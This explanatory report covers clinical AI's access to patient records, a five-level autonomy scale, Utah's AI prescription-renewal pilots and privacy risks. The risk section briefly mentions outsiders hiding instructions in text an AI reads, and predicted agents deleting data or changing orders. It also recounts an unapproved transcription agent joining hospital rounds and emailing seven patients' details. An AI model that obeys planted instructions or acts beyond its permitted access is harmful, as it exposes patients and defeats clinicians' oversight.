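# Clinical AI with access to patient records and authority over decisions: how it fails and how it is governed

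## How did clinical AI move from office tasks to patient records and decisions?

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does part of the work of caring for patients, such as writing up a visit, warning about a drug, estimating a risk, recommending a treatment or preparing an order. Hospitals and clinics have long used simpler programs for the clerical part of this work. The recent move beyond clerical tasks comes mostly from large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can read and write ordinary language. LLMs can process clinicians' written notes about their patients, which earlier programs could store but hardly use. Some products that process these notes now also prepare orders for the prescriptions or blood tests that might follow from them.

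Fully independent clinical AI remains rare. *Medical AI could move from treatment to prevention* (2026) summarises an article by Ahmad Guni, Hutan Ashrafian and colleagues at Imperial College London, which divides clinical AI into "advisory" tools, "co-pilot" tools that share tasks with a clinician who stays in control, and "navigator" systems that work with minimal oversight. The article places almost all AI in clinical use in the first two groups.

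### The record and the ways into it

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital file of a patient's notes, diagnoses, results, medicines and orders. The term also refers to the software that holds the file. Epic is the largest American supplier of this software, with 43.7% of the acute-care market according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). Oracle Health is another large supplier.

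A patient's record is more like several collections of data than a single document. Stanford Medicine built ChatEHR, a system that lets clinicians ask an LLM questions about a patient's record. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how users choose a time range and the kinds of data to include: notes, medication orders, laboratory results, diagnostic reports, procedure notes, other orders, and records from outside institutions. Some of this data is structured. For example, a potassium result has a value, a unit and a date, so a simple program can compare it with a threshold. A sentence such as "stopped the tablets in March because of a cough" may matter more, but it doesn't have that structure.

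Software usually reaches these stores through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard format and interface for health records. FHIR divides a record into small units called resources, such as a blood-pressure reading or a prescription. A program can request all of one patient's potassium results since January and receive them in a predictable form, largely regardless of which company made the EHR. Most of the data in ChatEHR arrive this way, but Shah and colleagues found that referral records and information about organ transplants came in other formats, which the system handles separately. For complex patients, gathering the FHIR data took over 95% of the response time. A program has to assemble the "whole record" for each request, and the LLM does not receive anything the program leaves out.

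Read access is permission to view a record, and write access is permission to change it or place orders in it. An organisation can grant either one alone, and can limit it to some types of resource. Write access can also be limited to drafts. A FHIR prescription has a status, such as "draft" or "active", and a program that may save only drafts can write prescriptions that do nothing until a person signs them. Decision authority is permission for a system's output to take effect in a patient's care, with or without a person approving that case, so it determines whether the signature is needed.

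### From dictation to orders

Each new kind of tool used more of the patient record than earlier kinds, or did more with the information in it. None of them replaced the earlier kinds. In 2026, vendors were still releasing dictation and scheduling products alongside their newest agents, often in the same package.

Dictation software turns a clinician's speech into text, and scheduling software fills appointment slots and staff rotas. On 19 August 2026, Oracle (2026) announced that physicians could dictate directly into clinical documentation through its Clinical AI Agent. The same week, Epic presented Teamwork, a scheduling module for clinicians and staff. People using tools like these still supply every clinical statement and make every clinical choice.

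Rule-based alerts extended software from office tasks to clinical content. They are a form of clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a particular patient. For example, a rule written in advance can show a warning if the medicine list contains lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, and the doctor enters a potassium supplement, because the combination can push potassium too high. A doctor can inspect such a rule and disagree with it. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's software guidance, updated in January 2026, tools fall outside device regulation if a physician can independently review the basis for their recommendations. The Los Angeles Times article *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (2026), by an emergency physician who works for an AI company, gives drug-interaction warnings as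 the textbook example of such tools.

A risk score replaces the written rule with a statistical model. Developers fit the model to past records, and it computes the probability of an outcome, such as readmission, from a new patient's record. The doctor sees a number or a ranking and usually cannot trace it to a specific line of reasoning. Epic's latest version, Curiosity, presented in August 2026, generates likely sequences of future care, while conventional models predict a single outcome. Yale researchers tested it on 3,000 patients who had left an emergency department after treatment for abdominal pain. Fierce Healthcare reports that Curiosity predicted admissions after a return visit better than a conventional machine-learning model. The Yale paper is preliminary and has not been peer reviewed, and Epic does not plan to build the tool into its EHR until March 2027.

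Ambient scribes draft notes from the consultation itself, so software starts to write the patient record as well as read it. WashU IT, the technology office at Washington University in St. Louis, describes how clinicians use one called Abridge. The clinician runs the app on a phone, and it records the conversation with the patient's permission, can tell the speakers apart, and drafts a note. Oracle launched a scribe in the UK on 16 February 2026 after trials at three NHS trusts, according to Digital Health's *Oracle Health's clinical AI agent launches in UK after NHS pilot* (2026). It also drafts care plans and follow-up actions, and clinicians review and approve the drafts, as Horton (2026) reports in *Oracle rolls out clinical AI note taking tool across NHS*. The Digital Medicine Society's *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026) reports that such tools cut documentation time by 31 to 47% in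 pilots, but can also introduce factual errors into the record.

Chart summary tools use an LLM to condense years of notes. Stanford first tried a separate web application, launched in January 2024, but clinicians had to copy and paste text from the chart into it, which limited its use. ChatEHR sits inside the EHR and places the record directly in the model's context window (the text it can process at once), splitting the record into chunks if it is too long. Stanford opened ChatEHR to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers on 9 September 2025, and in roughly three months 1,075 trained users ran 23,000 sessions. Summarising was the most common task. In a sample of 719 summaries, Shah and colleagues estimated an average of 0.73 fabrications (statements with no support in the record) and 1.60 inaccuracies (statements that contradict it) per summary. The users had all watched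 a training video that stressed the need to verify the output. Epic's equivalent is far more widespread, with over 16 million uses a month by Epic's count.

The newest step is the clinical AI agent, a system that pursues a clinical task over several steps, using tools such as record searches or order entry. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* gives the example of evaluating a patient for a possible heart attack, where an agent would have to work out which tests to order, in what sequence, and how to interpret the results. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* requires an agent to plan, retain some context or memory, choose tools, and adapt to intermediate results, and it excludes systems that merely chain several LLM calls together. Ardic (2026) treats memory as optional. Both leave human oversight out of the definition because they separate what a system can do by itself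 from what it is allowed to do.

Commercial products already prepare orders. Oracle (2026) announced on 2 February 2026 that its agent could draft orders in the US from the conversation in the room, including laboratory tests, imaging, and new and refilled prescriptions. A physician reviews and approves them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Health expands clinical AI agent*. The same month, Epic began offering doctors a charting tool that also suggests orders from the recorded visit, according to Southwick (2026) in *Epic says AI charting for clinicians gets strong feedback*. A product called an "agent" may do no planning, since it can draft an order from a transcript in a single pass. When an agent does work through many steps, its output may rest on hundreds of intermediate results that the user never sees, as *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research*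 points out, so the user can't verify those steps by checking the final answer alone.

In the interviews for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, physicians and nurses distinguished, apparently without prompting, between consulting a tool and handing it part of a workflow. One physician expected that "behind the scenes, it would organize the entire workflow." There is little evidence that agents do this well. Ardic found mostly technical validation studies, proofs of concept and conceptual frameworks, with relatively few prospective evaluations in routine care.

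### Five levels of autonomy

A single product can now summarise, recommend and draft an order within a minute, so "clinical AI" is too broad a label for deciding what to permit. In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, a viewpoint dated 24 November 2026, Jialin Liu and Siru Liu propose a five-level scale, A0 to A4.

An invented patient, Ruth, can illustrate how the levels differ. She is 64 and takes lisinopril for high blood pressure. She has a week of tablets left and messages her clinic to ask for more. Lisinopril can raise potassium and affect the kidneys, so her doctor would normally want a recent blood test before renewing it.

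| Level | Name on the scale | What the system does with Ruth's request | What must still happen before the pharmacy receives a prescription |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Shows her dose, recent blood pressures and last potassium result | A doctor decides, then writes and signs the prescription |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommends a 90-day renewal and a repeat blood test | A doctor weighs the advice, then writes and signs the prescription |
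| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Fills in the drug, dose, quantity and pharmacy, and holds the order | A doctor approves this particular order |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Compares her record with limits that the clinic set in advance, and sends the order | Nothing, if her case falls within the limits |

At A4, adaptive autonomous management, a system might go on to adjust Ruth's treatment over months as new readings came in.

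Liu and Liu stress two boundaries. They call the boundary between A1 and A2 the action-enablement boundary, because from A2 onward the system prepares something executable. At A1, Ruth's doctor has to enter the dose and the quantity, and may think about each while entering it. At A2, the system has already filled in both fields and the doctor only has to approve them. Liu and Liu therefore ask that the approval be explicit, informed and specific to the case. A doctor who signs forty renewals with one click would presumably not meet these requirements, even though the software would log forty approvals.

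The delegation boundary lies between A2 and A3. From A3 onward, nobody approves Ruth's renewal when it is issued. People still exercise judgement beforehand, when the clinic writes the limits, and perhaps afterwards, if a clinician checks a sample of completed renewals. Suppose the limits require a potassium result from the past twelve months and Ruth's is fourteen months old. The system should then pass her request to a doctor, which requires it to read the date correctly. Utah's pilots of AI prescription renewal are near this boundary.

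A level applies to a task and an action within a particular workflow, so one product can have several levels. Oracle's product documentation (2026) describes a Message Center Agent that handles messages like Ruth's by summarizing the relevant history and suggesting a reply. The summary looks like A0. If sending a message to a patient counts as an action, the reply looks like A2, because it is a finished draft that awaits a doctor's click, but it could also be classed as A1 if it is seen as suggested wording.

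Disagreements of that kind are the main reason for caution about the scale, which is a proposal whose reliability is untested. Liu and Liu state that their worked examples only illustrate the reasoning, and they call for independent evaluation of whether different people assign the same levels. Assigning a level to an action also does not certify that the action is safe at that level. For that they propose a safety case, a written argument that ties the authority to evidence from the actual deployment. They also regard greater autonomy as optional, and A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a task indefinitely.

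Other schemes number their levels differently, which can be confusing. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* has four tiers, starting with tier 0 for tasks that physicians should not delegate at all. Tier 0 therefore marks the highest stakes, whereas A0 marks the least autonomy. The American Medical Association released a framework on 13 October 2026 that has no ordered levels. According to Kallur's summary in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, the association asks what function the AI performs and, separately, what the AI may do and under what conditions.

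### Influence without authority

*A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* observes that a system may plan and act with great skill but hold little authority if a clinician has to approve each step before the system carries it out. A system with little authority can still influence decisions, and this is easier to miss because its permissions don't show it.

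At A0, the summary of Ruth's record leaves out a symptom she reported to a nurse at another clinic last month. She said she felt faint on standing, which can mean that a blood-pressure dose is too high. Her doctor reads the summary, sees good readings, and renews the same dose. The system has read access only and recommends nothing. The doctor makes the decision and could have opened the outside note, but the summary was meant to make that search unnecessary.

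The effect can also help the patient. A ChatEHR pilot user at Stanford described a lymph node biopsy for which almost 70 stains had yielded no diagnosis more specific than a malignant tumour of uncertain type. ChatEHR, which could only retrieve text, found an outside diagnosis of a particular skin-related cancer. As a result, the case went to specialists in skin pathology, who reached a definitive diagnosis. This is one user's testimonial and is not evidence of how often this happens.

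Screening tools influence care on a larger scale. One ChatEHR automation searches records for patients who might suit inpatient hospice care. Shah and colleagues report that 20% of the flagged patients whom clinicians confirmed as suitable were then referred. Clinicians made the decision in every case, but the software influenced which patients they considered, and they might not have considered a patient it did not flag.

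Some workflows show the AI output only after the clinician has formed a first view, and others show it from the start. The Digital Medicine Society notes that recommendations may shape diagnosis, treatment plans and communication with patients before any formal review, and that a "human in the loop" has a place in the workflow but does not necessarily provide meaningful oversight. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes clinicians as shifting from making decisions to reviewing AI output. Reviewers are susceptible to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite contrary evidence or to miss what the system did not flag.

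It is therefore doubtful that summaries are safe by default. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* places summarisation in a tier for output that is low risk, is readily verifiable and does not directly enable action. Ruth's summary meets the last criterion, but the Stanford sample casts doubt on the other two. Half the summaries in that sample contained two or more unsupported claims, and finding them meant going back to the chart.

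### How such systems fail

Access to records and influence over decisions leave room for several kinds of failure:

- A system reads, reveals or changes more than its task requires, sometimes because an outsider has manipulated it.
- Its output omits, distorts or fabricates what the record contains.
- One wrong item passes into later notes, decisions or systems that treat it as fact.
- A clinician accepts a wrong suggestion, or overlooks a problem that the system did not flag.
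- A system that tested well performs worse in real care, or drifts as patients, practice, data or software change.

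## Which clinical decisions may AI systems make today?

Most clinical AI in use today stays within levels A0 to A2 on Liu and Liu's scale, where a clinician makes or approves each decision. Utah has signed agreements that let AI systems renew prescriptions, and in one case write first prescriptions, without anyone approving each prescription beforehand, which is level A3. However, each agreement starts with a stage in which a clinician reviews every decision before it takes effect, which is closer to A2. The oldest pilot was still in that stage about seven months after it began. Utah does not use this scale, so the levels given to its pilots here are interpretations of their terms.

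The permission comes from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the state legislature created in 2024. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can waive a state rule for one company and one product, initially for up to 12 months, if the agency that enforces the rule also signs the agreement. These agreements do not change federal law. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

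### What Doctronic's AI may renew

Doctronic runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. Its contract with the state is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the word "draft", the parties signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (2026) reports that the service started in December and charged $4 per renewal.

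Under the contract, the AI may renew a licensed clinician's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug, alter a treatment plan or renew controlled substances (drugs such as opioids that the law restricts because they can be misused). The contract's drug list has 192 numbered entries, although news reports give 190 or 191. The drugs range from vitamin D and antihistamines to antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The state has since removed two: flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative found in some headache tablets.

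Lisinopril is on the list, so Ruth, the invented patient whose blood-pressure tablets are running out, could use the service if she lived in Utah. She would prove her identity and photograph her pill bottle. The system would read the label and query Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed medicines, to check that her dose hadn't changed. It would ask her whether the drug was working, what side effects she had, what else she took, what she was allergic to, and whether she had had the appropriate blood tests. If her answers fitted the guidelines, the renewal would go to her pharmacy, labelled as AI-generated. If they didn't, or if the information conflicted, the system would pass her request to a doctor. Ruth or her pharmacist could also ask for a doctor at any point.

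Ruth's last potassium result is in her clinic's EHR but not in Surescripts, so the system may have only her word that she had the test, and possibly no value at all. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined this gap in its *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026). It concluded that an EHR provides a clinical narrative while Surescripts provides a record of filled prescriptions, and that the difference matters most in chronic disease care, which is what the pilot provides. The office still decided against requiring EHR access, partly because an estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and might lose the service. It recommended instead that Doctronic ask each patient for permission to retrieve the EHR, or offer a free video appointment, and note the reason if the patient declines both.

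Part of their reasoning is weak. The memorandum describes the drug list as already excluding medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, so a full record would add little. But the list includes lisinopril, which does need such monitoring, and metformin, for which the memorandum itself calls kidney results relevant. It also proposes that Doctronic have current laboratory values on file before renewing the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and a blood chemistry panel before renewing the diuretic chlorthalidone. Those proposals make sense only if some drugs on the list need monitoring.

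### Three phases of shrinking review

The contract reduces human review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends the renewal itself and a doctor reviews every one afterwards. After that, doctors review 5 to 10% of renewals each month. There is also a quarterly analysis of the cases the system escalated and a yearly review of its overall performance. The first phase corresponds to A2 and the other two to A3.

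Some press accounts describe the phases differently from the contract. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company samples 10% of cases in the second phase, but the contract requires a review of all of them. The state has tightened the first phase since signing the contract. Each group of medicines now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group, and the office must approve the move. If the groups match the nine drug classes in the contract's list, doctors would have to review 2,250 renewals in advance before the whole list could move to phase two.

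The published contract lists what Doctronic must measure in the first phase, including how often doctors agree with the AI. It does not set a required agreement rate, and leaves the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to decide whether the rate is high enough. The office now describes a numeric agreement rate as an ordinary condition for moving a clinical pilot to lighter review.

### The licensing board asks for a halt

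The Utah Medical Licensing Board, a group of mostly doctors that advises the state, learned of the agreement only after it was made. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because the prescriber has to reassess the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug still works. KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* reports that the board also said the state should have consulted it first.

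The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials said their main reason was that a licensed doctor was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that Doctronic reports monthly, and that the office can change or cancel the pilot. They invited the board to examine the data with them and to comment on future proposals. They also said the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting.

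Review of every renewal makes phase one safer, but it addresses only part of the board's complaint. The board worried that the system would authorise refills without clinical oversight, and phases two and three remove the prior check. In May, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) warned the state that designs of this kind change human review from continuous to episodic. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, asked the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

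In response to the protest, the state set up a working group with the board, and its May memorandum took up criticisms that members of the medical and pharmacy boards had made in public. Besides the removal of flecainide, officials proposed that anyone renewing a blood thinner first answer questions about bleeding, recent declines in neurological function, new painkillers and planned procedures, and that any positive answer go to a doctor. They also proposed banning AI renewal of short steroid courses. All of these drugs were on the list that clinical experts reviewed before launch, which suggests that the first review missed problems the board would have caught.

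### Five months of results

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests and escalated the other 28% to a doctor. The first doctor to review the renewal recommendations agreed with 91% of them. For the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor then reviewed the case. After this second review, doctors had agreed with 97% of the renewal recommendations. Doctors judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

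At those rates, the system would recommend 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests and escalate the other 280. The first doctor would accept about 655 of the 720 and want more information on about 65. After the second opinion, there would be about 22 that neither doctor endorsed. In phase two, all 720 would go to the pharmacy before any doctor saw them, including the 65. About 87 of the 280 escalated requests would not have needed a doctor.

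The 97% figure is biased upward because the second doctor saw only the cases the first had questioned. The second review could therefore turn a disagreement into an agreement, but not the reverse. Nobody knows how many of the 655 accepted renewals a second doctor would have questioned. Fierce Healthcare attributes the gap between 91% and 97% to ordinary disagreement between reviewers. That is plausible, but if so, a second doctor should also have questioned some of the accepted renewals.

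The result also calls for caution because the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They also judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a fainting episode, or Ruth forgot to mention it, the doctor would see no problem and agree. Agreement measures whether doctors would have made the same decision, which is useful to know, but it doesn't show whether patients stayed well. Measuring outcomes such as hospital visits would need a longer follow-up and a comparison group.

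According to the state's earlier status page, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious incident after about three months. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and its doctors as posing anywhere from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to manipulate the system found potential vulnerabilities, though officials judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. Officials also wrote that they did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, because they had scheduled most measurements of it for later phases.

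The pilot's 91% is more relevant to renewing prescriptions than a much higher figure that often appears beside it. Doctronic told the state that its AI's treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of cases, and Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) repeats this figure in defence of the pilot. It comes from a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, whose authors include both of the company's founders. The study compared treatment plans for new complaints, such as a sore throat. Deciding whether someone should keep taking a drug they have taken for six years depends more on old results and gradual changes.

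How Doctronic handles the overcautious escalations will also matter. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. But state officials wrote in their data sheet that they welcomed overcaution in a new system and were not rushing to reduce it, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A more permissive version would also differ somewhat from the system the doctors reviewed.

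The state has started an independent review of the data, but published accounts of the pilot include no results from it. About seven months in, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one. The pilot's 12-month term ended in October 2026, and it could continue only with a new decision by the office.

### The pilots announced in October 2026

On 5 October 2026 the state announced three more clinical pilots, bringing the total to five. The earlier two are Doctronic and Legion Health, which has an agreement for mental-health refills. The table compares the three new pilots with Doctronic.

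| Pilot | What the AI may do | First stage | Later stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 existing medicines | A doctor reviews each renewal before issue, now for 250 prescriptions in each drug group | A doctor reviews all renewals after issue for 1,000 patients, then 5–10% a month |
| August AI | Renew about 148 existing medicines | A prescriber reviews each renewal before issue | Review after issue |
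| Nolla Health | Assess acne and write a first prescription for one of eight creams or gels | Two doctors review each prescription before issue, for 100 patients | A doctor reviews prescriptions weekly after issue for 400 patients, then at least 10% a month |
| Expect Fitness | Assign diagnosis codes and draft exercise plans for pelvic-floor problems | A physical therapist reviews each plan | Less review, if regulators approve in writing |

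August AI's pilot is the most similar to Doctronic's. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's summary, its system checks requests against Surescripts and screens for drug interactions, gaps in treatment and suicidal thoughts. It serves stable adults and can't change a dose. Utah seems to have learned from the first pilot. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that the August AI agreement sorts drugs by risk, starts with the safer ones, and adds better EHR integration and an outside evaluation. August AI also needs written approval from regulators before it reduces human oversight.

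Nolla Health goes a step further than Doctronic because its AI chooses the treatment itself. When Doctronic renews lisinopril, a doctor has already diagnosed high blood pressure and chosen the drug. Nolla's app scans the patient's face, scores the acne from clear to severe, and picks a treatment based on that score and the medical history. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes Utah as the first state to let an AI program prescribe in this way, though a doctor still checks each of the early prescriptions, each of which also carries a clinician's name.

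The state has tried to offset the wider authority by limiting the pilot to lower-risk patients and drugs. The pilot accepts adults with mild to moderate acne and excludes pregnant patients and people with weakened immune systems. It does not cover oral drugs, including isotretinoin, a strong acne medicine, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. Nolla must report adverse events within 24 hours. Its chief executive, Luis Wenus, argues that the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. His argument is fair for the creams but weaker for the diagnosis, because a patient whose rash is not acne may be harmed by spending months being treated for the wrong condition. This time, Nolla met with the licensing board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the prescription reviews.

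In the Expect Fitness pilot, women with incontinence, pelvic pain or problems after childbirth fill in a questionnaire. The system uses their answers to assign diagnosis codes and draft a home exercise plan, with no medicines involved. The aim is to let a few physical therapists treat more patients remotely. An unsuitable exercise is easier to stop than a drug, but here too the AI makes a first assessment. The state classes both Expect Fitness and Nolla as "care pathway" pilots, which it scrutinizes more closely than refills.

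Utah also signed framework agreements with its two largest health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health. A department has to propose each pilot and the state has to approve it, so the agreements alone don't authorise any particular AI system. At the announcement, Jim Hotaling, a surgeon and the university system's chief innovation officer, described a tool that had found, deep in a young patient's record, that three male relatives had died of sudden cardiac death before age 40. Hotaling confirmed the history with the patient, who then received treatment for a dangerous heart rhythm. Because the tool had no authority to decide anything, the case is a good argument for A0 and A1 but doesn't bear much on whether to permit A3.

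### ADVOCATE and the adjustment of treatment

A US federal programme called ADVOCATE aims at a harder task than any of Utah's pilots. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds ambitious medical research, has launched it to build AI agents for managing cardiovascular disease. The agents are meant to adjust treatment for heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly. Doctors usually raise the doses of several heart-failure drugs in steps, checking blood pressure, kidney function and potassium at each step. An agent that did this by itself would be at A4.

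ADVOCATE is a development programme and does not authorise hospitals to let an agent manage heart failure in routine care. Its target is a submission to the FDA within 24 months, after which the FDA would still have to decide whether to authorise the product. Utah's companies, by contrast, gather their evidence while treating patients under a temporary waiver.

### The case for delegation, and the objections to it

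Supporters of the pilots point to a shortage of clinicians. Doctronic states in its proposal, which is part of its contract, that 24 of Utah's 29 counties have too few primary care doctors in at least part of the county. Medical Economics (2026) cites a projection by the Association of American Medical Colleges of a national shortage of up to 86,000 physicians by 2036. Dan Liljenquist, Intermountain's chief strategy officer, expects up to 40% of today's providers to retire by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). If doctors' time is scarce, a doctor who spends a few minutes on a renewal has less time for other patients.

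The second part of the case is lapsed medicines. Estimates link failure to take medicines as prescribed with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting the prescription. If the same share applied to deaths, that would be roughly 37,500 a year. But his 30% includes people who can't afford their medicine, and easier renewals don't lower drug prices. Faster renewals could therefore prevent only some of those deaths, and the pilot has not yet measured how many.

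I find the comparison with ordinary practice more persuasive than the death toll.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy notes in its memorandum that many clinics process refill requests in a queue, where a covering clinician approves them with limited review of recent results. Most states, including Utah, also let pharmacists give an emergency refill based on the dispensing history alone when they can't reach the prescriber. An AI system that asks every patient about side effects and interactions could be more thorough than either process. But the office concedes that this comparison isn't a complete defence, because a local pharmacist may know the patient and can talk to her face to face, which a text exchange with an AI doesn't reproduce.

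The saving in doctors' time is also still a forecast. In phase one a doctor reviews every request, so the pilot creates work for doctors. If the escalation rate stayed at 28% in the later phases, doctors would still have to review that share of requests.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, has opposed the pilots from the start. When Doctronic launched, the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, warned that using AI without physician input poses serious risks to patients and clinicians. Critics at the time feared that people with addictions would manipulate the system, and that it would miss subtle signs or interactions that a doctor would catch. Excluding controlled substances largely addresses the first fear. The second is harder to dismiss, because the five-month results depend on which questions the AI asked.

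Whyte also objects that these permissions could lead to broader ones. In June he told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Reason, that the renewals were a "slippery slope" and asked whether diagnostic tests would come next. Less than four months later Utah authorised Nolla's AI to assess acne and choose the first treatment. That partly bears out his concern, although the state approved Nolla under a separate agreement, with safer drugs and more involvement from the licensing board. Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, sees a similar risk of "scope creep" within a single product. TechTarget reports her warning that once an organisation has accepted a system, the vendor may change it significantly without facing the same scrutiny again.

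Whyte told the Los Angeles Times, in comments about Nolla, that AI tools that practise medicine on their own should meet the same high standards as humans, and that he doesn't think they can. Doctronic's Oskowitz, however, has called his company's AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor". The pilot's published data don't compare outcomes for patients whose renewals came from the AI with outcomes for those whose renewals came from a doctor, so they support neither view.

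## What can go wrong when an AI system is given access to patient records?

Access to patient records lets an AI system harm patients even when its clinical suggestions are sound. It may open or change more data than its task requires, or send what it reads to the wrong people. Staff may connect it to patient data without approval, and outsiders may hide instructions in the text it reads. Doctronic's pilot has already raised the opposite problem, which is that a system with too little access may renew Ruth's lisinopril without knowing her potassium level.

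### Permissions wider than the task

Suppose Ruth's clinic installs an agent to handle renewals. The quickest way to set it up is to give it a doctor's access rights. Doctors can often open any chart in their clinic, because nobody can predict which patient they will see next. The clinic relies on training, professional duty and the threat of discipline to keep them out of charts they have no reason to open, but none of these restrains software. An agent with the same rights could also open thousands of charts in an hour, so a mistake or an intruder could expose far more charts than one curious doctor could.

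Even people sometimes misuse patient records they are permitted to open. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *PHIPA Decision 298* (2025) concerns a doctor who, according to three hospitals, searched their shared EHR for newborn boys and then contacted the parents to offer circumcisions through his private practice. His permissions controlled which records he could open, but not what he used them for.

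Wide permissions are riskier still when they include write access. Bettelheim (2026), in *Health care's emerging risk*, reports warnings that agents with broad access to EHRs, billing systems and communications platforms could remove information, change passwords and modify doctors' orders. These are predictions, not reports of hospital incidents. But write access is already common in modest products. OIPC BC, British Columbia's privacy regulator, notes in its guidance that some AI scribes enter visit information directly into the patient's record. A clinic that thinks of its scribe as a typing aid may not realise that it has let the software change the record.

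### Tools that nobody approved

A hospital can't limit a tool it doesn't know about. A doctor might install a transcription app on her own phone, or paste a difficult case into a public chatbot to save time, when nobody has checked what the company does with the patient's information. *The rise of AI scribes*, by the Canadian law firm Aird & Berlis, lists what healthcare organisations should find out first, including whether the vendor trains models on patient information, shares it with third parties, stores it abroad or keeps the audio after making a transcript. The vendor should also have a duty to report breaches to the organisation.

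Bettelheim reports on a survey of 250 health security and AI strategy officials, which the digital security company Imprivata commissioned. In the survey, 72% said that AI tools or agents were being deployed without formal approval from the IT department. Agents were in production at 28% of organisations, and another 44% were piloting or testing them.

These figures need some care because Imprivata sells products that control agents' access, so it benefits if hospitals worry about that access. The 72% is the share of leaders who reported unapproved deployment, not the share of tools that lack approval. A leader at a large hospital could answer "yes" because of a single unapproved app. The 28% also depends on what respondents called an agent, a word that vendors apply to products that do no planning.

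Some clinicians may not know which tools their employer allows. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, another vendor's survey, found that only 51% of respondents who knew of their organisation's AI policies were aware of any that listed approved and unapproved tools. The figure excludes respondents who knew of no policies.

### How a meeting assistant disclosed seven patients' details

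An unapproved AI transcription tool, Otter.ai, caused a privacy breach at an Ontario hospital on 23 September 2024. It joined an online meeting where hospital doctors were discussing patients with liver disease, and recorded it without notice. It then emailed the people on the invitation a summary and gave them access to the transcript, which included the names, diagnoses and treatment of the seven inpatients discussed.

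The account belonged to a doctor who had left the hospital in June 2023. Scassa points out in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* that his AI agent attended the rounds although he no longer did. The table is based on the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter to the hospital dated 27 October.

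| What happened | Which control failed |
|---|---|
| The doctor received the meeting invitation at his personal email address | Hospital policy required a work address, which the hospital could have closed when he left |
| He left in June 2023, and the organiser kept him on the invitation | The hospital did not remove all of his access on departure |
| In September 2024 he installed Otter.ai on his own device, and it could read his calendar | The hospital had not approved the tool, and his privacy training in 2021 and 2022 had not covered AI |
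| The tool used the calendar link to join the rounds | Nobody stopped an unexpected participant at the entrance to the meeting |
| It emailed the summary automatically | Nobody had to check the content or the recipients first |
| The hospital told the doctor to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, and he did not respond to that request | The hospital did not contact the company itself |

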